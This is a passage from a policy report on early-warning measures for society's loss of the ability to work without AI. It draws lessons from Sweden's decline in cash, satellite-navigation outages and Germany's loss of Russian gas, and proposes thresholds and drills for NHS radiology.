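The theory also applies only loosely to the reversion times that drills measure, because switching off all AI is a large shock. Reversion times could lengthen simply because staff have left or nobody has updated the manual. They are still worth tracking, because a service whose reversion time has grown from three days to six is closer to its impact tolerance, whatever the cause.

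A trend in reversion times takes many drills to establish. If results typically vary by a day either way because of things like illness or a busy week, a service would need at least eight drills in each of two years to distinguish a one-day increase from chance. A small service could never run that many, so only a large change in its reversion time is useful.

### Ranking the measures

Most of the measures that change first are cheap because they use figures employers already record, such as the number of training places. Drills cost more, and they give useful warning only if the service sets its alarm threshold well above 100 percent coverage.

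The unreviewed share of decisions also tends to rise early. According to Hochstein's account of the study, an engineer or researcher at Anthropic would need 424 hours to read everything their agents produce in a week. They could read less than a tenth of it in a 40-hour week.

The table starts with the measures that give the longest warning before the capacity is lost. Some lead times come from the radiologist example, and the rest are rough judgements.

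| Measure | Lead time before the loss | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People starting training | 16 years in the example | Low | Good for jobs with formal training |
| Newly qualified or junior staff joining | 11 years in the example | Low | Fairly good as a number, poor as a share of hires |
| Share of work people still do without AI | Probably years | Medium | Moderate, because the amount of practice people need is unknown |
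| Unreviewed share of decisions | Probably years | Medium | Weak, because it doesn't measure ability |
| Fallback coverage, measured in drills | 5 years in the example with an alarm at 117%, none at 100% | High | The best available, if drills are long enough |
| Number of people able to do the job | 4 years in the example with an alarm at 800 | Low | Good, but misses lost practice |
| Tests of staff working without AI | Perhaps one to several years | Medium | Good for the people and tasks tested |
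| Plans to retire a manual process or old system | Months to years | Low | Good, but misses gradual decline |
| Reversion time, measured in drills | Perhaps months to years | High | Good for large changes, poor for small ones |
| Adoption and spending | Long at first, none once adoption levels off | Low | Poor |
| Critical services with a Tier 1 component | Little or none, since the number rises when a fallback goes | High | Good if suppliers disclose their AI |
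| Layoffs and unemployment | Little or none | Low | Poor |
| Critical slowing down | Unknown | High | Untested for AI |
| Price at which users would give up AI | Unknown | Low | Poor, because it leaves out harm to others |
| AI exam scores compared with experts' | Unknown, since the alarm went off in 2023 | Very low | Very poor |

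## Checking the measures against cash, satellite navigation and gas

Most of the lead times in that ranking come from a hypothetical country with 1,000 radiologists. No society has lost AI long enough to test them, so the closest real evidence comes from older forms of dependence. Sweden has almost stopped using cash, much of the world now gets its position and time from satellites, and Germany lost its main gas supplier in 2022. In each case, someone had published figures beforehand.

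### Cash in Sweden

Swedes would fall back on cash if card and phone payments failed. In 2010, 40 percent of people had paid cash for their latest purchase in a shop. That share fell to 10 percent in 2023 and 5 percent in 2025, according to *Payments Report 2026* (2026) from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank.

Arvidsson, Hedman and Segendorf (2018), in *När slutar svenska handlare acceptera kontanter?*, tried to predict when shops would stop taking cash. They surveyed 741 shops in spring 2017, when 97 percent still took it and it made up 18 percent of sales. They assumed that a shop accepts cash only while the profit on cash sales covers the cost of handling it, which gives a break-even level:

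r* = c / (x − v)

Here r* is the lowest yearly cash sales at which accepting cash still pays, c is the fixed yearly cost of handling cash, x is the profit margin, and v is the variable handling cost per krona of sales. The average shop had a fixed cost of 175,000 kronor, a margin of 32 percent and a variable cost of 0.27 percent, so it needed cash sales of about 550,000 kronor a year. That is 6.5 percent of its turnover of 8.5 million, which the study gives as about 7 percent. Cash use had been falling by 15 percent a year, and at that rate the average shop would reach the threshold on 24 March 2023.

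Newspapers around the world reported the date, but its precision means little. With a threshold of exactly 7 percent, the same calculation gives October 2022.

Cash became about as rare as the study predicted. The Riksbank reports that small businesses that accept cash estimated in 2025 that it made up 7 percent of their customers' payments. Cash purchases tend to be small, so its share of sales is probably lower. Yet 88 percent of shops still accepted cash three months after the projected date, according to *Acceptans av kontanter som betalmedel* (2023), a survey by the Swedish trade federation Svensk Handel. In the 2026 edition, the figure was 85 percent, and 78 percent of shops didn't expect ever to stop accepting cash. Each survey covered only 300 shops, so the three-point fall could be due to chance.

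Shops' answers in the study suggested that profit was a poor predictor of what they would do. The study's formula assumes that every cash customer leaves a shop that refuses cash, but 46 percent of the shops expected to lose no more than 5 percent of their sales. At the average shop's costs, these shops would already have been better off without cash in 2017, when only 3 percent of shops refused it. Shops cared most about how customers would react, and many underestimated what cash cost them because they overlooked the staff time it took, which averaged 113 minutes a day.

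*Old Soldiers Never Die* (Arvidsson, Hedman and Segendorf, 2025) nevertheless concluded that Sweden was cash-free on the projected date. It defines a cash-free society as one where cash is no longer a generally accepted means of payment, which is hard to reconcile with 88 percent of shops accepting it. Customers may still have felt that shops were refusing cash. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2024* found that in 2023 half of Swedes had wanted to pay cash and been refused. If 12 percent of shops refuse cash, a customer who tries six different shops has a 54 percent chance of being refused at least once.

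#### What disappeared first

The services behind the shops shrank much faster than the number of shops taking cash.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank branches paying out cash | 660 (2017) | 134 (2022) | −27% |
| People who paid cash for their latest shop purchase | 40% (2010) | 5% (2025) | −13% |
| Cash machines | 2,672 (2018) | 1,863 (2025) | −5% |
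| Shops other than grocers that take cash | 88% (2020) | 75% (2026) | −3% |
| Grocers that take cash | 95% (2020) | 95% (2026) | 0% |

The branch figures come from the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2022*, which also reports that no major bank had paid out cash over the counter since April 2022. The number of bank counters where people could deposit cash fell by about 85 percent between 2017 and 2024, according to the Swedish Government. Small businesses that have stopped taking cash give the difficulty of depositing it as one of their main reasons.

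The share of shops accepting cash was therefore a late indicator. Grocers' acceptance of cash did not change while the banks closed most of the counters.

Sweden acted slowly on an early warning about cash. The Riksbank asked parliament in March 2016 to require banks to provide cash services, as ATM Marketplace's *Sweden's central bank calls for restraint in dash to cashlessness* (2016) reported. The requirement took effect in 2021 and led Bankomat, the banks' cash-machine company, to open 12 sites in areas without a machine, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2021* (2021). The decline in cash services then slowed, possibly because of the law. A similar duty on shops came only in July 2026, ten years after the warning, so it can't be the reason most shops still took cash before then.

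#### A target that banks met while the machines were down

The law measures access to cash by distance. No more than 0.3 percent of the population may live over 25 kilometres by road from a place to withdraw it. The number of such places fell by about 20 percent between 2020 and 2025, but the share of people living beyond that distance also fell, from 0.25 percent in 2023 to 0.21 percent in 2025.

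In mid-2025 Bankomat took over its own cash deliveries from a security company. The change caused problems for several months, and at times up to 30 percent of its cash machines were out of service. Some counties had only one or a few working machines. The banks still met the legal target for withdrawals, largely because the target counts the tills of ICA supermarkets. According to the Riksbank, those tills make up about 41 percent of the withdrawal points that banks count, but they serve only customers of two banks, and only if the shop has enough cash. The supervising authority calculated that banks could remove 838 machines from Sweden's three largest cities and still comply.

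A measure of capacity gives a different result. People withdrew 58 billion kronor from machines in 2025 and spent 963 billion at card terminals, according to the Riksbank's *Statistics on payments*. If cards failed and people tried to buy the same things with cash, the machines would have to pay out about 17 times as much as usual. In 2018 it would have been eight times as much. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because notes can change hands many times and people would postpone some purchases. But the ratio doubled while the number of machines fell by only 30 percent.

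The Riksbank now advises households to keep about 1,000 kronor in cash for each adult. Sweden has a little over eight million adults, so if everyone did this, their cash would cover about three days of the country's card spending. Since 1 July 2026, food shops and pharmacies have had to accept cash at staffed tills, with certain exceptions, according to the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*. Banks must also provide services for depositing takings and for getting change, without which a shop would be of little use as a fallback.

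Sweden is building a second fallback. Banks, shops and card companies agreed to make card payments work offline for up to seven days, for essentials such as food, medicine and fuel. Offline card payments may well cover more purchases than cash could, but they wouldn't help if the cards themselves stopped working.

### Satellite navigation

Satellite navigation systems such as the American GPS supply precise time as well as position. Mobile networks and power grids use the time signal to synchronize their equipment. No country has lost these systems nationwide for weeks, so estimates of the damage this would cause come from economic studies.

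*Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019) compared ten US industries with how each would have worked using the next best technology. It estimated the benefits of GPS since the 1980s at $1.4 trillion and the cost of a 30-day outage at about $1 billion a day, possibly more in the planting season, when farmers rely on GPS to guide their machinery. According to GPS World's *What value does precise timing hold for GPS*, the outage estimate assumed that other countries' satellite systems would fail too, which is the equivalent of losing all AI and not just one provider.

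The UK government's *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* summarises the latest estimates by the consultancy London Economics. The consultancy estimates that satellite navigation benefits the UK by £13.62 billion a year, or £37 million a day, and that losing it for 24 hours would cost £1.42 billion, about 38 times the daily benefit.

This is possible because the two figures measure different things. The benefit figure presumably compares today's economy with one that had always used other technology, and so had kept its paper charts, radio beacons and trained navigators. The outage figure is for an economy that relies on satellites and suddenly loses them. Part of the gap arises because the outage is a surprise, and part because substitutes have disappeared. Economists who calculate only what AI adds to output would miss the second part.

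The estimated benefits of satellite navigation also grew much faster than the estimated loss per day of an outage. London Economics' first study, *Economic impact to the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2017), put annual benefits at £6.7 billion and the loss from a five-day outage at £5.2 billion. In the later study, benefits were about twice as high, but the average loss per day rose only from £1.04 billion to £1.09 billion, for an outage of seven days instead of five. Measured by use, dependence would have appeared to double. The comparison is rough because methods and prices changed between the studies.

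#### How the studies treated backups

The size of the loss depends heavily on what people can go back to. RTI International's *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy* says the effects would depend on how quickly industries could return to the technology they used before GPS. London Economics estimated that backups could prevent up to £4.2 billion of the £5.2 billion loss if all users adopted them, but few users had them.

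The best real test so far suggests that maintaining a fallback makes a large difference. In 2022, interference disrupted satellite navigation around two major US airports, Denver and Dallas–Fort Worth. London Economics' *Flying blind* (2024) reports that delays, diversions and cancellations at both airports were comparable to the annual average. Aircraft carry other navigation equipment, and the US aviation authority deliberately keeps a reduced network of ground beacons. A map of where aviation uses satellite navigation would have shown both airports as highly exposed. But these disruptions were local and short, so they don't show how aviation would cope with a month without satellite navigation.

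eLoran, a modern version of a 1940s ground-based radio system, was a possible backup for ships and telecoms companies. Its signals are much stronger than satellite signals, so they are harder to jam. The United States switched off its older Loran network in 2010. Britain ended its eLoran navigation service at the end of 2015, after neighbouring countries closed the transmitters it also relied on. Two years later, London Economics named eLoran one of the two most widely applicable backups and put the cost of reviving three masts at about £50 million over 15 years, according to RNT Foundation's *$1.32B/day Damage w/o GNSS* (2017).

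If eLoran could avoid only a quarter of the £4.2 billion, the masts would pay for themselves if the chance of a five-day outage over the 15 years was above about 5 percent. This leaves out the cost of receivers. A government might doubt that the risk is that high, but it would have to be very confident that it isn't to reject the masts on cost alone.

London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* found signs that firms' own incentives to buy backup timing were too weak, given the wider economic damage a disruption would cause. A data centre, for example, bears its own losses in an outage but not those of its customers' customers. Britain included a new eLoran system in its 2023 plans for resilient navigation and announced funding in 2025, a decade after closing the old service.

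In this case the earliest sign was governments' decision to switch off transmitters, which they announced in advance. Anyone could have counted the transmitters for almost nothing. The cost studies were much more expensive, and in Britain they came after the switch-off.

### Russian gas in Germany

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Germany got about 55 percent of its imported gas from Russia and had no terminal of its own for importing liquefied gas by ship. Judged by current use, it was one of the world's most dependent large economies, and many people expected a cut-off to be ruinous.

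Nine economists disagreed within two weeks of the invasion. In *What if?*, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) estimated that an immediate stop to Russian energy imports would reduce German GDP by 0.5 to 3 percent over the first year, effects they called "substantial but manageable".

Their argument depended on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other inputs can replace a missing one. Suppose gas accounts for 1 percent of an economy's spending and the economy loses 30 percent of its gas. In the production formula used earlier for AI, output falls by 0.4 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, and by 2.3 percent with an elasticity of 0.1. If nothing can replace gas, output falls by 30 percent. Even a very small ability to replace gas therefore prevents most of the loss.

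Industry thought this ability was close to zero. The chief executive of BASF, a chemical company that uses gas as fuel and as a raw material, warned that a cut-off could cause Germany's worst crisis since the Second World War. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models. The economist Tom Krebs, in a study for a trade-union research institute, estimated that the loss could reach 12 percent of GDP.

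The test came when Russia reduced deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany from June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that Germany bought much more gas from other countries and used about 20 percent less, with industry cutting its use by 26 percent and households by 17 percent. The economy went through a mild recession. Production fell sharply in energy-intensive industries, but total industrial production declined only slightly.

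Moll and Schularick had also worked on the 2022 forecast, so they were judging their own prediction. But the figures for gas use and production come from official statistics, and nothing like the predicted collapse took place. It is harder to say how much of the lasting weakness in Germany's energy-intensive industry, and in its wider economy, is due to the loss of cheap gas.

#### Does current use overstate dependence?

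This is the strongest evidence that measures of dependence are too pessimistic. Engineers and managers who knew the factories well overestimated the loss, while economists, most of whom didn't know them well, came closer. A manager can see that a furnace needs gas, but can much less easily see from inside one factory that a customer could import the product ready-made or that another firm could switch to oil. BASF, for example, could make less ammonia in Germany and buy it from abroad. Companies also had a reason to exaggerate the loss, because they were arguing against an embargo that would cost them money.

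If the same is true of AI, a hospital that reports it can't work without its software may be honestly mistaken. Most ways of coping aren't worth looking for until people need them, so a survey or map made beforehand will miss many of them.

The German case doesn't count against measuring dependence as a loss, though. Bachmann and colleagues measured it that way, asking what would happen if the gas stopped and how far people could replace it, and they gave a useful range. The measure that failed was the share of gas that came from Russia, which ignores substitutes.

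Germany's adaptation also depended on conditions that another society might not have:

- *Other suppliers.* Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and exporters of liquefied gas could all deliver the same product. Germany opened its first floating import terminal in December 2022, after less than a year of planning and building.
- *Time.* Six months passed between the invasion and the end of pipeline deliveries. Germany used them to fill its storage sites, which were nearly full by November.
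- *Prices.* Wholesale gas briefly cost more than ten times its usual price, which gave everyone a reason to save. The government's main relief scheme subsidised most of a household's past consumption, so anyone who used less still saved the full market price on each unit.
- *Luck.* The winter was mild, and China's weak economy left more liquefied gas for Europe.

Some of the loss also fell on poorer countries. European buyers outbid them for liquefied gas, which contributed to power cuts in Pakistan and Bangladesh. A study that counts only German losses therefore overstates how adaptable the world was.

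The first warning had been that the German storage sites controlled by Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, were unusually empty in autumn 2021, months before the invasion. Russia's share of imports had been high for years, so it could not be used as a warning. As in Sweden, the state of the fallback changed before the headline measure did.

### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Germany lost a gas supplier but kept most of its gas. The closest AI equivalent is the Pentagon's replacement of Claude. Losing all AI would be like Germany going through a winter without gas from any supplier.

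Open-weight models on a hospital's own computers could serve as a reserve, like gas in storage. But a fault or attack that affects all similar models might make this reserve unusable too.

Prices would probably guide people's use of AI less well than they guided gas use in Germany. If a shortage of computing power made AI ten times as expensive, marketing firms would cut back and leave more for hospitals. But if a court or a government banned a model, nobody could buy it at any price. A clinic that gets AI free with its records software would see no price rise to prompt it to use less.

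A bigger difference is that AI is spreading through many functions at once. When gas ran short, German firms could call on engineers, builders and foreign factories that were still working normally. Losing AI might leave many services looking for the same people. Suppose a region has 1,000 retired or office-based workers who could move into essential jobs at short notice, and ten services each need 300 of them to run without AI. Each service could pass a drill held separately, because it could draw on the whole pool. If all ten lost AI at once, they would need 3,000 people, and the region could fully staff only three of them. Elasticities estimated from the loss of a single input don't account for this competition for workers.

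AI can also take over the work of maintaining its own substitutes, which neither gas nor satellites could do. When card payments displaced cash, people at the Riksbank noticed and argued for a law. People also designed the terminals used to replace Russian gas. But an AI system may update the manual for working without AI, plan the drills, and write the software that takes over when it fails.

Suppose a bank keeps an old rules engine as the fallback for its AI fraud filter. The engine contains no AI and passes a two-week drill every year. But fraudsters change their methods constantly, and for the past three years AI agents have written and tested the engine's new rules. On the first day without AI, the engine would catch 90 percent of the fraud it was built to catch. If nobody could write new rules, and that share fell by five percentage points a month, it would catch 60 percent after six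 months. The yearly drills correctly measured how well the fallback would work for two weeks, but not how well it would work over a longer withdrawal.

A longer drill would reveal the problem, but the bank could find it more easily by recording who last updated each fallback and whether that person could do so again without AI. In Sweden, the equivalent check would have been to ask where a shop that accepts cash could deposit its takings.

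## Combining the measures into a warning system

A warning system helps only if someone acts on what it finds, such as that nobody can update a bank's fallback system without using AI. Each measure therefore needs an owner with the power to act, a threshold, and an action agreed in advance to take if the threshold is crossed. Five measures are probably enough for hospital imaging, and the United Kingdom already collects some of the data.

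The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which covers every radiology department in the National Health Service, found that 75 percent of departments used AI and 58 percent used it to help interpret scans. Among departments that used it to interpret scans, only 13 percent said it had reduced their workload, while 15 percent said it had increased it. So only about one in 13 of all departments reported saving work this way, and most could presumably give up the software with little trouble. This is a good time to start measuring, because departments can still show how much work they do without AI.

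| Measure | Owner | Source | Frequency | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors starting radiology training | National training bodies | Enrolment records | Yearly | Fewer than 410 | Fund more places in the next intake |
| Recruitment freezes | Regional NHS managers | Hospital vacancy lists | Quarterly | Any freeze longer than three months | Lift it, or find staff elsewhere |
| Share of scans each radiologist reads without AI | Head of department | Imaging software logs | Monthly | Below 20% | Schedule sessions without AI |
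| Fallback coverage | Hospital chief executive | Staff rotas and scan counts | Quarterly | Below 120% | Hold a drill within three months |
| Drill result | Hospital inspectorate | Observers' counts | Every two years, and after a coverage alarm | Essential scans not all reported by day three | No cuts to reading staff until the hospital passes |

### Choosing the thresholds

The training threshold comes from the census. The Royal College of Radiologists expects the NHS to lose the equivalent of 972 full-time consultants (senior doctors) to retirement over five years, or about 194 a year. If recent rates continue, roughly another 105 a year will leave before they turn 60. The NHS therefore needs about 300 new consultants a year to keep the same number. But 6 percent of trainees drop out, and 78 percent of those who finish have become consultants three years later. To produce 300 consultants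 a year, about 410 doctors must start training each year (300/0.78/0.94).

The UK had 2,137 doctors in radiology training in 2025. Since training takes 5.8 years on average, about 370 must have started each year, and probably more in recent years because the total has been growing. The UK is therefore close to the threshold. It has increased its number of radiologists partly by recruiting abroad, which would be harder if other countries had lost AI too.

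The threshold for coverage depends on how fast coverage is falling and how long it takes to restore:

Alarm level = 100% / (1 − d)ᵀ

Here d is the yearly fall in coverage and T is the number of years a repair takes. If new radiologists take six years to train, the alarm level is 120 percent when coverage falls by 3 percent a year and 145 percent when it falls by 6 percent. At the 3 percent rate, a hospital that could hire qualified radiologists within six months would need 102 percent, but hospitals can't all count on doing that at the same time.

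The 20 percent threshold for reading scans without AI is a guess, because nobody knows how much practice radiologists need. For that reason, the action it triggers is easy to carry out.

Coverage also depends on the standard of care. In NHS breast screening, two people read every mammogram, and AI could replace one of them, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* found that this would cut the number of human readings by about half. Suppose a centre screens 1,000 women a week and keeps only enough staff for 1,000 readings. Without the AI, its coverage would be 50 percent if each mammogram still needed two readers, and 100 percent if one was enough. The centre should settle the standard before it calculates coverage, or it will be tempted to choose the easier one.

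### Why a single national index misleads

A government might want to combine the measures for all its critical services into one score, because one number is easier to follow than dozens and attracts attention. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, accepts these advantages but warns that such an index "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions".

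Two invented countries show how. The figures are fallback coverage.

| Service | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 140% | 95% |
| Electricity | 130% | 90% |
| Water | 120% | 90% |
| Ambulances | 110% | 85% |
| Hospital imaging | 0% | 90% |
| **Average** | **100%** | **90%** |
| **Lowest score** | **0%** | **85%** |

Country A has the higher average, so it ranks as better prepared, although it couldn't read any medical scans without AI. Its spare capacity in payments offsets this in the index, but bank staff couldn't read the scans. Capping each service at 100 percent would lower Country A's average to 80 percent and reverse the ranking, but that average would still make the country look mostly fine.

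The weights can reverse the ranking too. The average gives each service a weight of 20 percent. With the other four services sharing the remaining weight equally, Country A would score 112 percent if imaging counted for 10 percent, but only 75 percent if it counted for 40. Country B scores 90 percent either way. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements" and points out that equal weights are a choice as well. It recommends testing how much the results change under other weights, which would at least expose the problem here.

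A geometric mean, which multiplies the five figures and takes the fifth root, makes it harder for a strong service to offset a weak one. Country A would score zero because its imaging coverage is 0 percent. If that coverage rose to 1 percent, patients would notice almost no difference, but the country's score would jump to 47.

The lowest score is better for a warning system, but it also has faults. If Country A's coverage for payments fell from 140 to 20 percent, its lowest score would still be zero. One bad measurement can also determine the whole result. A published list of the services below 100 percent, with the coverage of each, is better. A government that wants a headline figure can use the number of services on the list, which needs no weights.

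Averages also hide differences within a single service. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that the UK has 32 percent fewer radiologists than it needs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each have a shortfall of 28 percent, but within Scotland it ranges from 16 percent in the south-east to 50 percent in the north. A radiologist who specialises in the gut also probably can't fully cover for one who specialises in the brain. A hospital should therefore calculate coverage separately for each type of scan it can't do without.

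### False alarms

Suppose a regulator watches 200 services, of which 10 are losing their fallback. It uses a cheap test based on staff records, which catches 80 percent of those 10 but wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. The test raises 27 alarms, 8 real and 19 false. If the regulator ordered every flagged service to hire more staff, it would be wrong about 70 percent of the time, and services would soon stop taking it seriously.

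A drill can distinguish real alarms from false ones. Suppose drills detect 90 percent of the failing fallbacks and wrongly fail 5 percent of the working ones.

| | Losing their fallback | Fallback sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All services | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Flagged by the records test | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Also fail the drill | 7 | 1 | 8 |

About seven in eight of the remaining alarms are now real. At £50,000 a drill, the 27 drills cost £1.35 million. Drilling all 200 services would cost £10 million, find about nine of the ten failing fallbacks instead of seven, and produce nine or ten false alarms instead of one. Each additional failing fallback would cost nearly £5 million to find, which might be worth paying for an electricity grid but probably not for a small clinic.

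These numbers assume that the drill and the records test go wrong for unrelated reasons. If a flu outbreak temporarily empties a radiology department, the department may fail both in the same month even though its fallback is normally sound. The regulator could wait a few weeks before the drill, if the last safe date is later than that.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how many services are losing their fallback. If 60 of the 200 were, the same records test would raise 62 alarms, 48 of them real. The regulator could then reasonably act on some alarms before holding a drill.

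### Overstated fallbacks and rehearsed drills

Hospitals and firms supply most of the figures, and they have reasons to distort them. Hospital managers will be tempted to overstate coverage if a low figure would prevent them from cutting staff, and to understate it if a low figure would bring extra money. The Royal College of Radiologists' estimate of the shortage also deserves some caution, even though every department contributes data, because the College represents the profession that would benefit from more radiology posts. Payroll records, software logs and the date of the last drill are harder to distort than a manager's estimate of coverage.

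A hospital can also prepare specially for a drill. In May 2022, Ulm University Hospital in Germany simulated a 72-hour failure of all its computers, compressed into three hours. Most of the staff involved were not supposed to know about the drill beforehand, but the hospital had spent eight months preparing for it. Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) report in *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* that fewer than 2 percent of the hospital's units had their own plan for such a failure when preparations began, and 87 percent had one by the day of the drill.

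This was a success for the hospital. Pfenninger and colleagues consider the preparation more valuable than the drill. Even with that preparation, they expected departments to manage only a quarter to a third of their normal output. Radiologists could still have read images at the scanners and written short reports, but they could not have used the software that analyses blood flow after a stroke or checks the lungs for signs of disease. But an inspector who wanted to know how well an ordinary hospital would cope would have learned more by visiting eight months earlier, before the preparation.

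The timing of a test matters too. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that switched off its main information system from 2:00 to 3:30 in the morning, after warning every department. It had 1,936 inpatients, but staff issued only 22 prescriptions through the emergency system. The middle of the night was the right time to upgrade the servers, which was the purpose of the shutdown, but a shutdown at that hour would have been far too easy a test of the fallback.

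Unannounced drills avoid some of these problems, and health authorities already use them for other purposes. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) describes 73 drills in which actors posed as patients with a suspected infectious disease at emergency departments and clinics. An inspectorate could similarly send a hospital 50 old scans without warning and ask its radiologists to read them without AI.

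Staff have reasonable objections to surprise drills. In *IN SITU*, a study of simulations in emergency departments, they worried that the drills took people away from real patients and left no time to discuss what had gone wrong. Hospitals also cancel many drills. *Design of simulation-based medical education* gives cancellation rates of 28 to 67 percent, and mentions heavy patient loads and staff shortages as reasons to cancel. This biases the results, because the drills that go ahead are on quiet days. An inspectorate should publish the number of cancelled drills alongside the results, and provide extra staff so that fewer are cancelled.

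According to the review *GENESISS 2*, hospitals mainly use unannounced simulations to audit a system and announced ones to train people. A warning system needs both, but only the unannounced simulations should count towards the threshold. Hospitals can run announced ones for practice as often as they like.

The inspectorate should also run drills at a few services chosen at random from those that raised no alarm. In the earlier example, only 2 of those 173 services were losing their fallback, so ten random drills would have about a one in ten chance of finding either. Random drills are useful mainly because no hospital with a false record could be sure of avoiding one.

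### Who pays for spare capacity

Even if companies report honestly, those that keep backup staff have higher costs. Suppose a company reads a million scans a year for hospitals and charges £20 a scan. It employs 25 radiologists it would need only if its AI failed. At £120,000 each, they cost £3 million a year, or £3 a scan. A competitor without them can charge £17 and win the contracts.

Keeping the radiologists could still be worthwhile for society. If a long withdrawal of the AI has a 2 percent chance of happening each year and would cost the company £30 million and its patients £300 million, the expected annual losses are £0.6 million for the company and £6 million for the patients. The company saves money by letting the radiologists go, while the patients bear most of the risk. If every company had to keep its radiologists, a competitor couldn't gain an advantage by letting its own go,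 though hospitals would pay more for each scan.

Training already has a similar problem. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that English hospital trusts must pay half the cost of each training post and don't always take up the posts on offer. In the rest of the UK, central bodies pay the whole cost and the problem is much smaller. Trusts have good reason to hesitate, because 28 percent of recently trained radiologists who stayed in the NHS became consultants in a different region from the one that trained them. Central funding would probably do more for the fallback than asking each trust to act in the public interest.

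As long as radiologists are scarce, training more of them may pay for itself. Economic modelling for the College suggests that 10 percent more training places would save £100 million after ten years, because hospitals would spend less on overtime and outside companies. That argument weakens if AI saves radiologists a lot of time. The extra staff would then serve only as a backup, and somebody would have to decide whether to keep paying for them.

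### Making services report

Financial regulators already have the power to demand information but have made little use of it for AI. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) includes a survey of 28 authorities, whose data collection was mostly voluntary for firms. Fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year, and none did so more often. Few asked how critical an AI system was, and those that did mostly relied on the firm's own judgement. The Board found little evidence that anyone assessed substitutability in depth.

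Health ministries and inspectorates could require reports from hospitals. German law already requires large hospitals to take precautions against computer failures, as Pfenninger and colleagues explain. A legislature could extend such a duty to the loss of AI. In England, the Care Quality Commission already inspects hospitals and can require documents from them.

Reporting takes staff time that hospitals lack, which is a good reason to keep questionnaires short. The Financial Stability Board reports that its members suggested asking only a few high-value questions, and one authority said its voluntary survey had a very high response rate because the questions were simple. Four of the five measures for imaging use records that hospitals or training bodies should already have. Drills take the most staff time, which is another reason to hold most of them only after an alarm.

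A more serious objection is that a list of hospitals that can't work without a particular AI system would be very useful to an attacker. Pfenninger and colleagues left out some details of their drill for that reason. A regulator could keep the hospitals' names confidential and publish only regional totals, but its database would then be worth attacking, and patients wouldn't learn whether their local hospital was on the list.

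Compulsion could also slow the adoption of tools that help patients. Four fifths of the heads of UK radiology departments say they have seen patients' conditions worsen because of delays caused by staff shortages. If hospitals had to prove they had a complete fallback before buying AI, some patients would wait longer for a diagnosis, even though the AI might never be withdrawn. The College wants hospitals to use AI more for administrative work.

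The rule should therefore apply only when a hospital removes its fallback. A hospital could start using a new program at once, but would have to notify the inspectorate before it closed a reading team or stopped training people to work without AI. This would still delay some savings, since part of the gain from AI comes from no longer paying for the old method. The delay seems justified for hospital imaging and payments, but probably not for a service that people could do without for a month.

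### Existing trackers

Several public projects track AI's influence, but none appears to measure whether essential services could run without it. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators and news about AI's role in the economy, culture and social systems. It builds on Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people may gradually lose influence as institutions stop needing them. Its stated aim is to measure AI's influence over important functions, but this would not show whether people could take those functions back.

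In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a composite index of how power is distributed among AI companies, governments, civil society and others. They argue that a single index can change policy, as the United Nations' Human Development Index did by drawing attention to more than income. They have published a conceptual framework but no scores so far. The index would show who has power over AI, which matters for withdrawal scenarios, but a country could spread that power widely and still be unable to read medical scans without AI.

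Kim and colleagues also review existing indices. Stanford University's AI Index scores countries on research, infrastructure, public opinion and other aspects of AI. Several "readiness" indices rate how well prepared governments or companies are to bring AI into their services. A government that closed its manual processes to speed up adoption might improve its readiness score even though it could no longer fall back on those processes.

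The radiology census is closer to what a warning system needs, although it has no such purpose. It has a full response rate, appears every year, and counts trainees, leavers and recruitment freezes by region. It has gaps, though. The College warns that it may undercount AI built into scanners, because departments may not notice it. At least 654 radiologists now work mainly for companies that read scans remotely, more than twice as many as five years ago. Several hospitals could be relying on the same ones for help in an emergency.

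The College could fill the largest gap by adding three questions to its next census. How many urgent scans could your department report in a day without AI? When did it last report scans without AI for a full day? Which outside companies would you call for help? The College could then see which departments have no tested fallback and which plan to rely on the same company.
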